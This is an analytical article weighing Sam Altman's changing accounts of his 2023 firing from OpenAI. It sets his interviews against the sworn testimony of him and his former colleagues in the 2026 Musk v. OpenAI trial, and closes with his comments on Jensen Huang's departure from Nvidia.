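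He was more direct with Tyrangiel, who asked what the directors had meant by "consistently candid". Altman said there had been an "unfair characterization of a number of things". He denied that he had been sneaky and said the most he would concede was that, because OpenAI was moving so fast, "the board did not understand the full picture". This is probably the closest he came in these two years to accepting the candor charge. The directors had said that his lack of candor kept them from doing their job. He agreed that they had lacked information but blamed the company's speed, and they still disagreed about whether he had meant to leave them uninformed.

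He was also harsher about the directors than in the essay. He told Tyrangiel that things had got worse every day in the months after his return, with "another government investigation, another old board member leaking fake news to the press". He felt the people who had left had "really f---ed" both him and the company. As thezvi complained, he did not say which reports were fake, so nobody can check the accusation against Toner's examples or the newspaper stories.

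Altman's interview with Livingston, *Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI* (Livingston, 2025), came out on 12 March 2025 and covers his whole career in just over an hour. The setting was friendly even for a podcast, since Livingston had funded his first company and was a party to the disputed events at Y Combinator, and her co-host on The Social Radars, Carolynn Levy, had once been his lawyer. Perhaps for that reason he was less guarded, and he told them things about the reasons for the firing and his own ultimatum that he had left out of the essay.

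### The weekend as Altman tells it

Altman gave his fullest account of the negotiations to Bloomberg. He said he wished he had "taken a different tack" instead of demanding on Saturday that the whole board quit, although the demand "felt like a just thing to ask for" at the time. The two sides then argued about who should sit on a new board. Each thought some of the other's ideas were ridiculous, but Altman believed they broadly agreed.

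Altman had already told Fridman that he kept hearing a deal was almost done. He added to Bloomberg that the directors had said they were just waiting for legal advice. He recalled that he asked them, "Are you sure you're telling me the truth here?" and that they assured him he was coming back. He called Shear's appointment that Sunday night "real deception" and said he was never angrier during the whole period.

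Altman's account partly supports Toner, who had told The TED AI Show that employees heard early on that either Altman would return immediately, with no accountability and an entirely new board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She said that these were never the only options, and the final deal, which kept D'Angelo on the board, was neither of them. Altman's account confirms that he first demanded that every director leave, but not that he expected to pick all the replacements.

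thezvi objects that Altman leaves out the pressure he was applying. In his telling, Altman and his allies repeatedly gave the board public deadlines of about a day, and made it very clear that OpenAI would fall apart if the directors did not give in. Facing imminent collapse and unable to meet those terms, the board appointed Shear, who was willing to help bring Altman back and stepped aside within days. "That wasn't deception," thezvi writes, "and Altman damn well knows that now". He adds that he might have believed Altman if Altman had blamed the ultimatums on allies acting without him, but Altman did not even try to.

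The directors did face ultimatums. A source close to Altman told The Verge about the 5 p.m. deadline on the day it passed, and Monday's staff letter contained another. Omitting them makes the directors' behavior look more arbitrary than it was. But The Verge's source also said that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, which fits Altman's memory of a nearly finished deal. And thezvi does not really address the assurances Altman recalls receiving on Sunday that he was coming back. If the directors gave him those assurances while recruiting somebody else, he had a legitimate grievance, even if they still hoped to reinstate him later. The staff letter accused them of "negotiating in bad faith", although its signatories were on Altman's side. The exact words of the assurances come from Altman's memory, more than a year afterwards.

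He also judged the directors more strictly than himself. He called it deception when they told him something that turned out to be false, but attributed it to moving fast when they were not fully informed about what he was doing.

### What he knew about the reasons

In "Reflections", Altman wrote that the strangest part of the crisis was the "fog of war", and that none of his side could get "satisfactory answers about what had happened, or why". He had told Livingston that by the evening of the firing he and his colleagues understood a little more about the reasons, including his attempt to remove a director. The two statements are compatible, since he may well have found a partial explanation unsatisfactory. But someone who read only the essay would conclude that Altman had no idea why the board fired him, and he did not include what he had since learned.

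Tyrangiel thought Altman had "the clearest understanding of anyone who is not on that board". thezvi likewise believed that Altman knew far more than he was saying. Altman was more careful in a May 2025 interview with the Financial Times, which The Irish Times republished as *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2025). He called the affair "very painful and very embarrassing" and said that "no one, including me, really knew all of it at the time". That account is compatible with what he told Livingston.

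Altman's explanation of the directors' motives is harder to reconcile with the record. He told Bloomberg that the old board was "genuine in their level of conviction and concern about AGI going wrong", and suggested that the directors may have thought AGI was "right around the corner and we weren't being responsible with it". During the crisis a director, whom thezvi identifies as Toner, had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Many people mocked the remark. Altman said that he totally disagreed with her conclusions, but that this was what "courage of convictions actually looks like".

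The remark was generous to people Altman believed had wronged him, but it conflicts with what both sides had said before. Taylor had answered Toner by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not drive the decision to fire Altman. Toner, as Hetzner reported, rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the board and said the directors had acted because they could not believe him.

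These accounts can be reconciled. Directors who were seriously worried about AGI would have cared more than most about getting accurate reports from the chief executive, especially about safety reviews. Their fears could then explain why Altman's alleged dishonesty mattered so much to them, without being the reason they fired him. But Altman did not make that connection. Tyrangiel had suggested to him that the board members were purists who could not accept that a nonprofit was bound to lose the race to build AI. Both men explained the firing as a disagreement about the future of AI, with little mention of Altman's honesty.

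The Financial Times interviewer did raise the charge, asking Altman what he had learned and mentioning the criticism that he tells people what they want to hear, depending on what is expedient. Altman admitted only that he prefers to avoid conflict and had had to learn quickly how to run a complex company. A dislike of conflict could lead a chief executive to tell different directors different things without planning to deceive them, but Altman did not use it to explain what had gone wrong with the board.

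## Altman's sworn testimony and later remarks, 2026

On May 12, 2026, Altman had to respond under oath to the accusation that he had not been candid. He testified for about four hours in Oakland, according to Quartz, as a defendant in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### Musk v. OpenAI and its outcome

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In his 2024 lawsuit, he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity by building a for-profit business on it and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. His claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Michigan Public, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). He wanted the defendants to hand over up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit and the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the for-profit plans and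 accepted them, and that he sued only after failing to get control of the company.

Musk's lawyers spent a lot of time on the firing, although it was not one of his legal claims. The nonprofit's directors could not make Altman's firing last a week, so perhaps the nonprofit did not really control the business. Musk also alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer Altman's return and the change of directors. Altman was the most important witness for the defense, so anything that made him look dishonest helped Musk.

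On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final say, agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to Fortune (2026), the jury ruled only on whether Musk had met a three-year deadline, not on the merits of his complaint. Musk promised to appeal.

The jury therefore did not rule on whether Altman had been honest with the prior board in 2023 or on the stand. Gonzalez Rogers had told the jurors at the start that they could believe all, part or none of a witness's testimony, and they never had to say which parts of Altman's they believed.

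### Altman's account of the firing

William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, questioned Altman first. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the day live for The Verge, report that Altman said he was completely shocked. He said the directors told him on the video call that he had not been consistently candid and that they were not going to get into why. He objected to their plan to announce the firing in a blog post, which he said would cause chaos. "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," he recalled telling them. He said they answered that it was too late to stop it.

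Altman could have objected to the announcement and still accepted the firing almost at once, as he had told Fridman. But his objection matters for judging the directors, because WilmerHale found that they had not foreseen how badly the firing would destabilize the company. If Altman's memory is right, he warned them of this before they announced the firing.

Altman's testimony about the directors was harsher than most of his earlier interviews. "It felt like an incredible betrayal," he said, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). He said he had poured years of his life into OpenAI and was watching it "about to be destroyed". He had called the same directors well-meaning in 2024 and praised their courage in 2025. He may not have changed his mind about them, since he was describing how he felt in November 2023, but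 as a defendant he also had an obvious reason to show the jury that he was hurt.

On the candor charge, he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He added that he felt "badly for the misunderstandings"; he had also used the word "misunderstandings" on X in November 2023. In this, his clearest sworn answer to the charge, he denied intent. A chief executive can misinform directors by mistake, or leave them uninformed through carelessness, without trying to deceive them. Neither Luciano-Adams nor The Verge's reporters record him explaining what the misunderstandings were or giving his version of the particular things the directors said he had misled them about.

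The exception was the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman testified that he had held the controlling position in the fund only temporarily and had never received any money from it. He said that he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI and that putting anyone else in that position would have had adverse tax consequences. This explanation is plausible and more specific than the one OpenAI gave in 2024. It explains why he owned the fund but does not address Toner's complaint that he had not told the board.

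Altman also explained why he came back. The Microsoft job had tempted him because he could have worked purely on research. He was sure he could have "made a ton of money and had a much easier life" there, but he cared about OpenAI's mission and its people. According to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026), he said he was upset enough that he almost stayed away, but was "willing to run back into a burning building to try to save it".

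The image presents Altman as the rescuer, as does his remark that he had expected to "clean up a mess I didn't make". In both cases he was recalling what he thought at the time. But by his own earlier account, he contributed to the mess, both before the firing and through his ultimatum after it.

### The cross-examination

The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) gives the fullest record of Altman's exchange with Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer. Molo began by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so." When Molo asked whether he did not know, Altman changed his first answer to yes. He thought the jury should believe him but said he would not tell them what to think. Molo then asked if he always told the truth. Altman said he believed he was a truthful person, and when Molo repeated the question, he replied, "I'm sure there is some time in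 my life when I have not."

These answers made headlines, but they are poor evidence. Hardly anyone could truthfully swear that he has never lied, and a witness who did so would have been easier to discredit. The next few questions were more useful, and in reply to them Altman denied telling lies to advance his business interests. Asked whether he had misled people he did business with, he first said that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and then, when Molo pressed him, "I do not think so." He said he could not answer for those people on whether they would agree.

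Molo then named four witnesses who had called Altman deceptive: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman mostly replied that he had not heard the testimony or did not know exactly what they had said. Council (2026), in *I've seen Sam Altman in action plenty of times*, found it shocking how little Altman did to protect his reputation. When Molo asked if it was important to him to find out what was happening in the trial, Altman said yes, but that he had "a very busy day job" and could not be there every day.

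The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman said he disagreed with the four witnesses' assessments but did not explain why. A witness has good reason not to comment on testimony he has not heard, especially when the opposing lawyer is summarizing it. But the accusations were not new to Altman. Toner had made hers in public two years earlier, and he had rejected them then, so he could have answered their substance without knowing her exact words in court.

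In his one fuller reply, Altman said there had been "a breakdown in trust between me and the board" and "a big difference" of opinion. The first phrase closely follows OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, which also describes a breakdown in trust without saying whose fault it was. Altman would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying.

He also told Molo he had doubts that the candor charge "was the full reason," according to the Daily Journal, and added, "they asked me to come back the next morning." He seems to have meant that directors who thought him dishonest would not have wanted him back within a day. But WilmerHale had accepted the board's announcement, including the candor charge, as an accurate account of the reasons. Directors can also distrust a chief executive and still want him back if they think the company will collapse without him.

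Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman confirmed holding an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Molo accused him of keeping this from the US Senate in 2023, when Altman testified that he had no equity in the company. That answer was true of shares in his own name, but mentioning the indirect stake would have given the senators a more accurate picture. The stake also gives some support to Toner's complaint that Altman used to tell the board he had no financial interest in OpenAI, though it is unclear how much the stake was worth or whether the directors already knew about it.

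Molo also used Altman's pretrial deposition against him on a point unrelated to the firing. Altman had just testified that Musk once tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla, Musk's car company, but in the deposition he had said he was not sure. Altman asked to see an earlier part of the transcript for context, and Molo refused.

After Molo had spent more than ten minutes listing people who had called Altman a liar, Gonzalez Rogers wanted him to move on. She also reminded the jurors that lawyers' questions are not evidence. Savitt told reporters afterwards that the cross-examination was "character assassination". Reporters in the room disagreed about Altman's manner. Lopatto found him confused, hurt and very soft-spoken, while The Ringer's Katie Baker thought he was feigning the confusion.

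### What his former colleagues said under oath

The testimony Altman said he had not heard was more damaging than Molo's questions. In a video recording, Toner said that no single cause had led to the firing. The directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. According to The Ringer, she also spoke of his "habit of putting words in other people's mouths" to steer them. He allegedly used this method when he tried to remove her from the board.

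McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Futurism, and spoke of a toxic culture of lying at OpenAI. Murati, also on video, said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Her evidence deserves particular attention because, unlike Toner and McCauley, she had no decision to defend, at least publicly. She had told staff in 2023 that she did not support the firing.

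Sutskever testified in person on 11 May, the day before Altman. He confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He wrote that this was causing a loss of trust and productivity. According to Bloomberg, he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, so for him at least the decision was not sudden, though WilmerHale's criticism that the board acted too quickly still stands.

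The memo is the strongest of this evidence because Sutskever wrote it before the firing, when he was still OpenAI's chief scientist and had no rival company to promote. He now has one, Safe Superintelligence, which CTech reported was worth $32 billion. His phrase is also much blunter than anything the directors said publicly in November 2023. They knew that one of them had written the word "lying", but they chose the softer phrase "not consistently candid", which could also describe carelessness.

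However, in Ortutay and O'Brien's report, much of what he described in the memo was damage among OpenAI's executives. The public accusation was about lying to the board, which is a separate charge from lying to a subordinate. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the firing to ease internal management problems, and the memo helps explain why.

The four witnesses were also not fully independent sources. Toner said that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to confide his concerns, so what she and McCauley came to believe depended partly on him. It is still striking that two directors, the chief scientist and the chief technology officer all swore to some version of the same complaint. Altman answered that they were mistaken about him.

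In the same testimony, Sutskever said he had signed the staff letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. That reason doesn't imply that he had stopped believing what he wrote in the memo. It is now fairly clear that he regretted the consequences of the firing, though in November 2023 many people took his public regret as a sign that the case against Altman had failed. His explanation also weakens Altman's argument from the invitation to return, since Sutskever was one of the four directors who fired him and came to want him back for reasons unrelated to Altman's honesty.

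### The texts with Murati and the terms of his return

The trial also made private messages from the crisis public, including an exchange that became its most popular joke. On Sunday 19 November 2023, while others met to discuss his future without him, Altman texted Murati, "can you indicate directionally good or bad". He added that "satya [Nadella] and others" were anxious. The Ringer gives her reply as "Directionally very bad", and the Associated Press quotes "Sam this is very bad"; she may well have sent both.

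The texts are also decent evidence for one part of Altman's account. He told the jury that he had been in a "fog of war" and did not know what was going on, and in a message he had no reason to think a jury would read, he asked for even a hint. But his ignorance that day was about how the talks were going, and the texts do not show how much he knew about why the directors had fired him. They also complicate his 2025 complaint about the directors' false assurances that Sunday. At some point that day, Murati told him that things were going very badly. If her message came after the assurances, he had some warning that they might not hold.

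Molo was more interested in Altman's conditions for returning. Altman confirmed that he would return only if the old board left and the new one was "stable" and "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice. He had told Livingston much the same. Most chief executives would want a board like that, but the nonprofit's board existed partly to restrain Altman, and the directors he wanted gone had just tried to do so. His answer was useful to Musk's case because it suggested that Altman had set terms for who would supervise him.

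Molo also pressed Altman on whether he had vetted the new directors with Nadella's approval. Courthouse News reported that the jury saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed possible board members. Microsoft put forward 14 names, which Nadella testified were only suggestions. According to Lopatto (2026), only one of the 14, former Gates Foundation chief executive Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. None of the three directors who took over in November 2023 was on Microsoft's list.

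That count is good evidence that Microsoft did not choose the new board, but weaker evidence that it had no influence, since Microsoft could have objected to other people's candidates without those objections appearing in the count. Nadella told the court that he never got any details about why the old directors had fired Altman, and that as far as he was concerned it was "sort of amateur city".

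Musk's lawyers sought to show who really held power at OpenAI by playing a clip from the Fridman interview in which Altman calls the board's inability to make his firing last "its own kind of governance failure". When Savitt let him clarify, Altman said the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successor. This is formally correct, and it matters legally because the nonprofit's directors approved every step. But they approved his return and the new board while nearly all the staff were threatening to leave.

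Molo pointed out that Altman now sits on the board that decides who is chief executive, and asked if he would ever fire himself. "I have no current plans to do so," Altman replied. The question was partly for effect, since the other directors could outvote him.

### Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia

*Jensen Huang joins list of high-profile founders ousted from their own companies* (Casiano, 2026) reported on 12 November 2026 that Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had resigned amid a scandal. His supporters wrote a letter calling for his return. On 16 November, a day before the third anniversary of Altman's firing, the journalist Reed Albergotti asked Altman at a Semafor event whether Huang should go back. Albergotti reminded Altman of his own ouster and said the letter looked copied from the one Altman's supporters had drafted in 2023.

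According to *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026), Altman did not take a side, saying, "I don't think I know enough to answer that question." He called Huang a longtime hero of his, then added, "Heroes have flaws." He also expressed empathy for Huang and said he still remembered how it felt to be fired.

Altman had business reasons to be careful. Albergotti put Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio data center at roughly $105 billion, and CNBC had reported that Nvidia's board was not considering Huang's return, so Altman would have gained little by criticizing the directors. Still, he sympathized with Huang over losing his job but did not assume that the board was wrong. In Constantin's account, Altman did not say whether he now took the same view of the OpenAI directors who fired him.
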